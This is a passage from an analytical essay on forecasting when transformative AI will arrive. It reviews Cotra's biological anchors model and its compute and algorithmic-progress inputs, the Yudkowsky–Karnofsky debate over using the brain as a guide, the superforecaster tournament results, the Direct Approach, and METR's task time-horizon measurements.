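She then lengthened the halving times, because researchers had no benchmark to aim at and because she thought a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before the compute needed to train it halved. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" about the adjustment, and that some readers would prefer to shorten the times instead.

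The adjustment explains only part of the miss. The original finding for image classifiers, a halving time of 16 months, is equivalent to growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Combined with her projection for physical compute, that rate would have given a wait of 24 years, or 2044, so the adjustment added about seven years. The rest of the error in this input arose because the study measured slower progress than language models have since shown.

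Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier, which had become an easy task with few efficiency gains left to find, whereas the most capable models still have a lot of room for improvement. If that is right, Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction, because she expected progress on general ability to be slower than progress on a narrow benchmark when it was in fact faster.

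Her limit on total algorithmic improvement matters as much as its speed. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach the medium-horizon anchor's limit, a thousandfold improvement, in 2026.

Faster algorithmic progress therefore doesn't change when the medium-horizon median becomes affordable unless the limit also rises. Even at Cotra's slow rate, the requirement reaches its floor of 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP around 2040, and on her projections of prices and spending a developer could not afford that much compute until the mid-2040s. Astral Codex Ten claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. That is roughly true of the constant-growth calculation, which has no limit, but it is not true of her model unless the limit is removed too.

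The threefold estimate is uncertain. An Epoch AI analysis of December 2022 put the halving time at nine months, or about 2.5-fold progress a year. Crox used threefold but warned that algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than physical compute. Gains found on one generation of models may not carry over to the next, and they may not act as a simple multiplier on compute. He also thought the new methods of training models to reason might have raised the rate, perhaps to tenfold a year. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude would take 15, 12 or 8 years with annual algorithmic progress of 1.7-fold, threefold or tenfold, respectively.

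Some improvements are hard to express as a reduction in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the context window, the amount of text that a language model can take into account at once. The original version of the transformer, the network design behind these models, could in principle handle a window of any length. But beyond a fairly short length, it needed so much memory that the chips would have spent nearly all their time idle. A technique from 2019 made longer windows practical but reduced performance somewhat, and later variants recovered most of the loss. There is no clear answer to how many times less compute a model now needs for a long document, because the older design could not practically process one.

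### What happens when other people choose the inputs

Tom Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up its own development. Davidson originally assumed that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year and projected full automation of the economy around 2040. In a 2025 update, Crox raised the assumed growth to about twelvefold a year, combining four- to fivefold growth in physical compute with threefold progress in algorithms, and moved the date to about 2030.

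Epoch AI's numbers alone moved the date in Davidson's model only to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten presents the new date as the result of using them. The rest of the shift came from Crox's separate judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. From this he estimated that full automation would need 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, instead of the original 10<sup>36</sup>. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and treated anything from 1% to 10% as possible. Because much of the shift depends on this guess, the agreement between his date and current opinion supports the model less than it appears to.

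A forecasting tournament gives a very different result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of its questions, each answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters, matched Cotra's inputs closely enough for the organisers to run the answers through her model.

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
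| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> in 2025 (her 2022 figure) | 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that using the superforecasters' median inputs lowers the chance that somebody can afford the training run by 2050 from 46% to about 20%, and moves the median date from 2050 to about 2090. Their most aggressive inputs still give a median of about 2065. The doubling time of spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress, but they had answered a question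 about image classifiers, and applying an adjustment like hers hardly changed the result.

By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates for two of the superforecasters' inputs, the cost of the largest run and FLOP per dollar, had already passed their medians for 2024. The estimate for FLOP per dollar was also outside their 90% range. The written reasons that Hadshar collected help explain this. Some forecasters thought the cost of the largest runs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others expected a shortage of text to keep models small, or thought technology companies were about to cut back. In one team, five of the eight forecasters had used an old table of chip prices, so they predicted future prices worse than those already available.

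The exercise tested only part of the model. The forecasters did not estimate how much compute transformative AI needs, which *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* calls a very important driver of the result. They also did not endorse the date that their inputs produced, and they gave even later dates when answering questions about transformative AI themselves.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed more of the model and got earlier dates. In Hobbhahn (2022), *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, the best-guess version has a median of 2036 and the aggressive version 2032. He shortened the halving time for algorithms to between 1.3 and 1.6 years, and cut the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% and on the genome anchor from 10% to 1%. His largest departure was to assume that a transformative model would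 need about a third of the brain's running compute, where Cotra had assumed ten times as much as the brain. He reasoned that people have to learn from far less data than a machine can, and may need larger brains to make up for it. This change lowers running compute by 1.5 orders of magnitude and the training requirement under the horizon anchors by about 2.7. At Cotra's growth rate it brings the date forward by about seven years, so his forecast still depended a good deal on the comparison with the brain.

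Hobbhahn made one change that pushed the date later, which was to assume slower progress in hardware. In December 2023 he wrote that this assumption had probably been wrong. By then his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

He also objected more generally that Cotra's model treats the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed numbers, although it gives a distribution for the compute requirement. This makes the result look more certain than it is. In the constant-growth calculation, someone who thinks growth of 2.4-fold and 10.7-fold equally likely should expect to cross twelve orders of magnitude in either 2052 or 2032. Using one value midway between them, about fivefold, gives 2037 and hides both possibilities.

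Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra let readers vary her inputs, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as the current median. Using distributions for the growth rates would have widened the forecast, and a formal analysis of them might have shown that algorithmic progress deserved more study.

The blogger nostalgebraist had criticised the model on similar grounds. According to Astral Codex Ten, his main charge was that the model merely repackages an assumption that Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computing, will continue. Cotra's inputs only partly support this. Between 2025 and 2050, cheaper hardware adds 3.0 orders of magnitude, higher spending adds 2.7, and better algorithms add a little over 2 for the medium-horizon anchor. But spending and algorithms reach their limits in the early 2040s, and nearly all growth after that comes from cheaper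 hardware, so his charge is close to right for the second half of the century. His passing remark that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers turned out to be more damaging.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, and had seen faster progress since 2020 than she expected. The change of horizon alone could account for much of the revision, because the medians for the medium and short horizons are 3.5 orders of magnitude apart, or about nine years at her original growth rate.

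### One wrong input, or a date that sounded reasonable?

Astral Codex Ten presents this history as encouraging for forecasters. Cotra was right that more compute would keep producing better AI and that progress would be smooth enough to measure, and she was close on most inputs. Her date was wrong mainly because of one bad estimate, made worse by a few smaller errors in the same direction. She had warned readers about that estimate, and in 2020 there was almost no research she could have used to improve it.

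This account is incomplete because more than one number was wrong. The limit on algorithmic improvement has to change along with its speed, and the growth in physical compute after 2025 matters about as much. Some people also fault the model's structure. In a reply to Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher whose group Open Philanthropy had funded argued that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out the way AI speeds up AI research. This feedback may matter a great deal in the years ahead, but it is a poor explanation of the forecast's error so far because, according to Astral Codex Ten, it had barely begun to have effects by early 2026.

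A less charitable reading is that 2050 sounded respectable in 2020, and that the judgement calls drifted towards it without anyone meaning to mislead. If so, a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would only have led to more cautious estimates elsewhere. The model left room for such adjustments. Another forecaster, who changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what seemed right at the time, recalls getting a median of about 2030. When Cotra revised her own forecast to 2040 in 2022, she changed several inputs, mostly towards earlier dates, and attributed most of the revision to further thought and conversation rather than events. This suggests that the evidence available in 2020 was also compatible with a date earlier than 2050.

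Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the biological approach, goes further and contends that Open Philanthropy came to believe in a 30-year median through bad reasoning, and that this belief then governed its grants. The replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* give some evidence against this. The researcher mentioned above agreed that about 30 years fairly summarised the organisation's view in 2020, but recalled its staff refusing to share an opinion in case grantees adopted it. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model wrote that its basic argument was in place by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT made short timelines much easier to defend in public. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for work that pointed to earlier dates before opinion shifted.

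Cotra's choices do not all move the date in the same direction. Her assumption of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was bold, and it made her date earlier. The tournament is the closest thing to an independent check, because the superforecasters answered separate questions about prices, spending and algorithms and did not have to defend the resulting date. Their answers gave a date of 2090. Low expectations for spending and hardware were evidently common in 2022, so Cotra could have arrived at a date in the 2050s without aiming for one. However, the superforecasters may have shared her sense of what sounded reasonable.

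## Arguments for and against using the brain as a guide

Better figures for prices and algorithms can fix a forecast based on the brain only if the brain is a sensible guide. Some critics think that it isn't and that no correction to the inputs would help.

### What the brain shows, and how it might bound the date

The brain is the only known example of general intelligence. It runs on about 20 watts and, on Cotra's central estimate, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. It grows from a genome of 750 million bytes and learns what an adult knows in roughly a billion seconds. If those figures are about right, some design for general intelligence works within those limits. The figures don't show that people can find such a design, or how long the search would take.

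In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's model. He doubts that anybody will build transformative AI by the brute-force trial and error whose compute requirements the model estimates. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become broader. He also thinks compute is probably not the only obstacle. He points out that a climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, while Cotra's model leaves out known influences on AI development.

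Karnofsky values the model because it limits which dates are reasonable. Cotra projects that by 2060 a developer could afford to train an AI model ten times the size of a human brain, even on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt once. Researchers would also have had 40 years to find a cheaper approach. Karnofsky would therefore be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He would normally express that as a 60 to 65% probability of arrival by 2060, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

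| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10 to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25 to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

If this argument works, it mainly limits how much probability a forecaster can assign to very late dates. It constrains forecasts for the next few years less, because someone might find a cheaper method at any time. The argument also assumes that the expensive method would work, and that developers will have solved the problems of data and training environments by the time they can pay for the compute.

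### Yudkowsky's critique

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) denies that biology can provide even a bound. The essay is a mostly invented dialogue between him and a series of forecasters.

The earliest of these forecasts came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 from the workings of the retina that the brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. He extended a chart of computer speeds, found that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and expected strong AI at around that date. He was nearly right about the hardware, since a supercomputer reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Around 2006 somebody online added up the computation in all the brains that evolution had produced, got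 roughly 10<sup>43</sup> operations, and concluded that AGI was far away. This person thought Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a brain but wrongly left out the computation evolution needed to design one. Yudkowsky saw Cotra's report as the next in this series of forecasts.

Yudkowsky accepts that a new argument deserves consideration even if earlier ones failed, but he thinks these forecasts share a mistake. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Only the supply of compute has a graph that anyone can extend. As knowledge accumulates, the compute required falls, and at some point the rising supply will meet it. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that AGI will come eventually, but he can't derive a date because nobody can draw the other two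 curves.

Some forecasters use the brain's computation to estimate when AGI will arrive. One critic compares this to using the brain's energy consumption. The brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know enough about metabolism and electronics to see that brains and chips use energy in unrelated ways. The critic argues that brains and AI systems presumably also use computation in unrelated ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about either.

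The last step concerns new methods. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine learning contest, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. There was then no standard way to turn much more compute into much better results, so its makers combined many models rather than training one large one. Deep learning later provided such a way. Cotra's halving times imply that algorithms became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 AI result by using 50 times the compute. Yudkowsky does not believe this, and he expects new methods to make today's calculations just as inapplicable.

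Assuming faster algorithmic progress would not fully answer his objection. At a threefold gain each year, the improvement over those 15 years would be about 14-million-fold instead of 50-fold. But in 2006 deeper networks didn't train properly, so extra compute might have achieved little, however much was added.

If the whole critique succeeds, the anchor is useless. Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the compromise of centring a very wide distribution on the biological figure, because he sees no reason to centre it there.

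In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Open Philanthropy suggests that the biological estimate at least gives a soft upper limit on the compute required for AGI. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes a brain-sized network of the existing kind would work, which he considers probably false. He guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up to that size, would stall at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Yet he also called Cotra's dates predictably too late. His imagined opponents object that he can't easily hold both views, because her estimate is predictably too late only if scaling existing designs to brain size would probably work. He grants that there is "some justice" in this, and concludes that the biological estimate reveals very little about the date and that he has other reasons for expecting AGI sooner.

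### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of the critique attacks an assumption Cotra did not make. She had written that her median could be useful even if transformative AI came by a very different path, because once the expensive route became affordable, someone might take it or a cheaper one. The possibility of a cheaper route would, on its own, make her probabilities too low, but she thought other omissions, such as the time needed to prepare data, roughly offset this. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term and to understate it by about 2075.

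The remaining, narrower disagreement is whether the expensive route would work. Karnofsky did not expect the exact GPT design to be enough either, but he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, given decades of further work. He also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new paradigm would arrive by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs, and methods may have changed more often before 2012 because they were achieving less.

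He answers the energy comparison by saying that he would take watts seriously if AI performance rose steadily with the power usefully consumed, if machines were just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain, if they had shown insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like levels of power, and if no better measure existed. He thinks computation meets these conditions. This is a good reply to the charge that FLOP are as arbitrary as watts, because it rests on an observed relation between compute and performance. It is a weaker defence of any particular threshold, because performance can rise steadily with compute and still fall short of the human level when compute equals the brain's.

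The two also disagree about the track record. Yudkowsky cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, and notes that Cotra's 2020 report pointed to about 2050. Karnofsky says the fit is loose, and that his own median was 40 years away. A commenter on his reply fitted a line to past forecasts, and it predicted a gap of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. The line came closer to the law after the commenter removed every forecast later than 2100, which the commenter called arbitrary. A perfect fit would be a reason to suspect that opinion had influenced Cotra's adjustable inputs, and so to widen the forecast, but it would not show which part of her calculation was wrong.

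Karnofsky even counts Moravec's 1988 forecast, that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020, as evidence in favour of biological reasoning. He argues that most people at the time thought human-level AI was nowhere close, so if it arrives by about 2060, Moravec will have been much nearer the truth than they were. This standard is lenient, because someone who had picked 2015 at random would also have met it.

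He concedes that the anchors are no reason for someone who expects AGI soon on other grounds to change their mind.

### Whether events have settled the dispute

A 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay judged both sides partly right. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning, and the essay identified only two sharp changes in the history of AI. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of task that AI can complete began to rise faster around 2024, when developers started letting models compute for longer before answering. The essay judged the second change too small to be the shift that Yudkowsky had predicted.

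Yudkowsky did better on the date. Astral Codex Ten reads him as describing two ways AGI could arrive before 2050. Deep learning might succeed quickly, or it might prove slow and researchers would then look for a better method and probably find one. Events have so far followed the first path, so he was right to expect earlier dates, although the new method he emphasised has not appeared.

Yudkowsky and some of his readers go further and think the critique has been vindicated. They see models that reason at length as the kind of change he meant, because these models brought a large improvement without the hundredfold increase in training compute that had separated earlier GPT generations. Others answer that the extra computation soon becomes too expensive to keep increasing, so the change is small compared with the many orders of magnitude of compute that larger training runs have added. His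 guess about GPT-4 does not settle the matter either, because the much more capable models that came later add training in reasoning to the recipe he described.

Much of this argument concerns Cotra's choice to measure effective compute, which does not depend on the brain. Progress since 2020 has followed effective compute, which supports that choice, but a forecaster could keep the measure and replace all six anchors with a personal guess. Until AGI arrives, nobody can check whether a biological threshold would have been better than the guess.

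### One childhood or the whole of evolution

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ the most. Both are based on how human intelligence came about, but before Cotra's adjustments they are 17 orders of magnitude apart. A child needs far less experience than any language model, but starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection. In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, one person takes humans' modest need for data as a sign that AGI might need little too, and another objects that the human brain "comes highly optimized out of the box at birth".

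Resolving this requires some idea of what evolution passes on. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which acquires its content from experience during the animal's life, and a steering subsystem, which guides that learning. The essay's author had earlier suggested that evolution equips the brain with many specialised cost functions, which are measures of success that guide different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

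The size of the genome supports a division of this kind. Its 750 million bytes are 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses. A genome that small can specify a method of learning and a set of drives, but not most of the individual connections, which experience or general rules of growth must determine.

Training a language model doesn't match either anchor exactly. Like Byrnes's learning subsystem, the model begins with little or no knowledge. Its developers have already chosen the network design, the learning rule and the measure of success, which correspond roughly to what evolution put into the genome. Finding them took decades of research and failed experiments, which the FLOP count of the final run doesn't include. The lifetime anchor therefore suits a developer who already has a learning method as good as the brain's, while the evolution anchor suits one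 who must find such a method by blind search.

Yudkowsky suggests treating the compute used by evolution and the compute used by a single brain as ends of a scale, though he calls both bad anchors. Someone with unlimited compute in 1960 might have had to run a vast evolutionary contest between programs to build AGI. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, moved the compute requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards that of a single brain, and further knowledge should move it closer. If he is right, the evolution anchor deserves less weight each year and the expected date moves earlier. He would not use the scale to predict when the requirement will next fall.

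In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes takes the lifetime anchor seriously and asks how training would go if developers copied the way a brain learns. One difficulty is whether copies of a model can share what they learn. Suppose ten copies spend an hour on different things. One reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. Developers can train in parallel only if they can then merge the copies into one model that is no worse than if it had done the ten things in turn. Brains can't do this, and Byrnes assumes, as the most conservative case, that the artificial version can't either.

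That assumption lengthens the training without adding to its FLOP. To fit a billion seconds of experience into one year, a brain-like model would have to run at about 32 times human speed. If running at human speed takes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, this would take about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, which about thirty H100 chips could supply at full efficiency. Real systems would need more chips, and the chips might not exchange data fast enough. The amount of computation would be small by current standards, but each failed attempt might still take months.

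If developers find the brain's learning method, the date could be much earlier than Cotra's median. But developers can already afford the amount of compute in the unadjusted lifetime estimate, so the date would depend on when somebody makes the discovery, which forecasters can't predict from a projection of compute.

### Is evolution an upper bound?

Defenders of the evolution anchor usually treat it as an upper bound on the computation needed to build AGI. They argue that natural selection produced intelligence without foresight, and people can surely use computation at least as well. Critics object that evolution and AI research are too different to compare. One commenter below Karnofsky's reply describes them as separate paths through a space of possible designs, so the length of one can't be inferred from the length of the other. Someone responds that an upper bound requires only that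 the human path be no longer than evolution's. Another commenter adds that the paths are related, because AI researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain.

Even if people can always do as well as evolution, forecasters still have to estimate how much computation evolution used. Cotra's figure is 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, the online estimate in Yudkowsky's dialogue is about 10<sup>43</sup>, and Astral Codex Ten gives 10<sup>45</sup> when it describes Cotra's anchor. The estimate depends heavily on how much detail is needed to simulate a nervous system. Cotra assigns a worm's nervous system 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s. If a faithful copy needed ten thousand times as much, her total would also rise to 10<sup>45</sup>.

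These totals cover only nervous systems, not the environments they evolved in. Animals evolved among food, predators, weather and one another, and anyone repeating the process would have to simulate all this or find a substitute that takes less computation. A commenter on the same reply argues that nobody knows which environments AGI would need, and that the only safe upper limit is something like the complete history of the Earth since life began. A simpler substitute may well be enough, since an animal's surroundings matter only so far as they affect which animals survive, but an upper limit has to hold even if it isn't.

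Raising the evolution anchor's requirement a thousandfold to account for the environment would add about eight years at the growth rate that Cotra's inputs imply and about three at the later estimate. The delay would be longer in her full model, which gives roughly an even chance that someone could afford the original requirement by 2100. Prices and algorithms have reached their limits by then, so a requirement a thousand times higher would probably not be affordable this century. The anchor has only a tenth of the weight, so the change would give the overall forecast a longer late tail.

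### The selection effect

Another objection, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), would apply even if the computation were known exactly. Every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however improbable that was, so people can't infer from their own existence that evolution reliably produces intelligence.

Intelligence might evolve on one suitable planet in ten, or on only one in 10<sup>12</sup>. In a large enough universe, some observers would exist either way, and all of them would look back on a history in which evolution succeeded. But if the lower figure is correct, someone who repeated Earth's history would expect to need about 10<sup>12</sup> attempts. Cotra estimates 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP per attempt, so the expected total would be about 10<sup>53</sup> FLOP, and 10<sup>41</sup> would be enough only if the first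 attempt were very lucky.

Some evidence avoids this problem. Octopuses and crows solve novel problems, and their ancestors separated from the human line long before any of the three groups had a large brain. Human observers could have existed without clever octopuses, so the repeated evolution of such abilities suggests that it did not require extraordinary luck. This argument does not apply to the steps that all three lines share, such as the first nervous systems, or to the final step to human intelligence, which happened only once.

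The conclusion also depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that one exists favours theories with more observers. This supports the idea that intelligence evolves easily and largely removes the objection. The objection remains under other views.

Progress in AI offers further reassurance that is free of this selection effect, because people would be here to observe it whether machines learned easily or not. Present systems already see, use language and write programs, and developers built them with far less than 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Any improbable step that remains must lie in what these systems still can't do. If the selection effect is as strong as it could be, the evolution anchor is not an upper bound on the computation AGI needs, and a forecaster should allow more probability for very late arrival. The lifetime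 anchor would still hold, since the amount of computation a brain performs doesn't depend on how improbable its evolution was.

### Birds, aeroplanes and kidneys

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AGI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce intricate designs whether or not a simple one would work. He compared the brain with birds. In 1900 a sceptic could have said that human flight was a long way off because birds were complicated, poorly understood and far more efficient than any machine. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with an engine that had enough power for its weight, and their aeroplane did not need feathers, flapping wings or the ability to repair itself. Kokotajlo treats model size and training length as the counterparts of engine power.

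If the analogy with flight holds, it removes one common reason for expecting a long delay after machines match the brain's computation. That favours the anchors with lower requirements, and so an earlier date. But flight is a single, favourable example, and the Wrights also had to learn how to control an aircraft. The history of flight is also a reason to be cautious about predicted dates. Yudkowsky notes that two years before the first flight, people were saying it was 50 years away.

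Cotra compared a range of natural and artificial devices to estimate how far machines lag behind the brain. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in *Open Thread 422* on Astral Codex Ten, objects that most of these comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with AI in 2020. He says the comparisons gave a gap of about 2.5 orders of magnitude and would have given much the same gap 20 years earlier or later.

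A compute requirement estimated from the brain may not describe the algorithms of 2020, although Cotra's model starts counting algorithmic progress from that year. Someone who had used the same comparisons in 2000 would have started with the same requirement and applied 20 more years of improvement to it. The brain could still be a useful reference point, but this problem makes it harder to derive a date from it. The forecast should therefore cover a wider range of dates, with no clear shift earlier or later.

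### How efficient is the brain?

Yudkowsky is sure that a machine could match the brain with less computation. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and a rule of thumb in neuroscience holds that any task the brain completes at the speed of perception takes at most 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by performing an enormous number of operations at once. A fast chip can reproduce parallel work by doing the steps one after another, but slow parallel parts can't always reproduce a long sequence. Some tasks may therefore require far more operations in a brain than in a computer.

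Yudkowsky adds an argument about energy efficiency. To fire again, a neuron must pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of its membrane, and he estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so a machine working at that limit on 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. That is about seven million bits for every FLOP in Cotra's central estimate, but one FLOP involves many erasures, so the brain is closer to the limit than this ratio implies.

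Others dispute the estimate. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply calls Yudkowsky's testable claims about biological inefficiency wrong or at least easy to contest. Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that the bare limit is the wrong standard, because reliable operations need much more energy than the minimum and the brain also uses a lot of energy to send signals along its wiring. He considers the brain close to optimal when measured against what a working device could achieve.

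Cannell's argument, even if correct, mainly concerns energy per operation. A device could use the least energy per operation that physics allows and still run an algorithm that needs a thousand times more operations than necessary. FLOP-based forecasts depend on the number of operations, so near-perfect energy efficiency would not make the brain's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s a minimum for AGI.

Yudkowsky's view is about what is possible in principle. Karnofsky would not bet on developers building AGI in the coming decades with software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's. If they did make software 100 times as efficient, the model would run on 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, a thousandth of what Cotra assumed. Under her horizon anchors, the training requirement would fall by 5.4 orders of magnitude. This would move the forecast date about 14 years earlier at her growth rate and about five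 years earlier at the later rate.

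## Forecasts from measured trends in AI systems

A forecaster who distrusts the comparison with the brain can use evidence from AI systems alone. Researchers have estimated how much compute a language model would need to produce writing that passes for a person's. They have also extrapolated the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and modelled what happens as AI takes over the research that improves it. These methods avoid estimating the brain's FLOP/s, but they still require a threshold for AGI, which is nearly as hard to choose as an anchor.

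### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed what Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. It starts from scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model's loss falls as its size, data and training compute grow. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Some loss would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody's writing is fully predictable. The rest, called the reducible loss, measures how far the model's text still differs from human text.

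Suppose a judge reads a passage and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. Every token gives a little evidence. If a person wrote the passage, a perfect judge gains evidence at an average rate equal to the reducible loss, so halving that loss doubles the amount of text the judge needs. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose a length of passage over which imitating people would require the abilities in question. For research, a scientific paper is an obvious candidate.
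2. Work out how small the reducible loss must be for a trained judge to be still unsure at the end.
3. Use the scaling law to find the training compute that produces that loss.

Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind published a scaling law in 2022 that can be used to estimate the training compute required. Under this law, a well-proportioned model trained with GPT-3's compute, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, would have a reducible loss of about 0.27 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits). A perfect judge needs 4.6 nats to reach odds of 100 to one, so it would reach them after 17 tokens. To keep that judge unsure for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a paper, the reducible loss would have to fall almost 600-fold. Reducible loss is proportional to C<sup>-0.154</sup>, where C is training compute, so each tenfold fall takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. The model would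 therefore need about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

Human judges are less perceptive than a perfect judge. If a human needs ten times as much text, the requirement drops to about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. That assumption moves the date by 17 years at the growth rate Cotra's inputs imply, and by six years at the later estimate of that rate. Changing the passage length tenfold has the same effect, so the Direct Approach is at least as sensitive to these choices as Cotra's model is to the horizon.

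*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* explains why its result is an upper bound. A model can be better than people at a task and still be easy to tell apart from them. Copying everything about how people write should therefore be harder than doing their work, and developers would presumably find a way that needs less compute. Barnett put a hard upper limit at about 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and his central estimate between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP.

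The bound is weaker than it looks, partly because it extends the scaling law to about twelve orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used. A run of 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would also need about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> tokens, which is more than ten million times as many as GPT-3 was trained on and more than people have written. A scientific paper reports the results of months of work that does not appear in its text, so a model might learn to write convincing papers without being able to do the research.

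Epoch AI later combined the estimate with projections of prices, spending and algorithms. The default inputs give a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch AI warned that these results illustrate what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not its authors' overall view. Inputs from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament give a 53% chance by 2070 in this model, but their median direct forecast was below 4%.

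### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method uses task length instead of compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a particular kind of file from four file names. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

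To time the tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, and for 21 tasks without usable attempts the researchers estimated it. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. METR fits this curve to an AI's successes and failures:

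Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and an AI with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

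The same curve puts its 99% horizon at 35 seconds, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Under that assumption, the 99% horizon is about 100 seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

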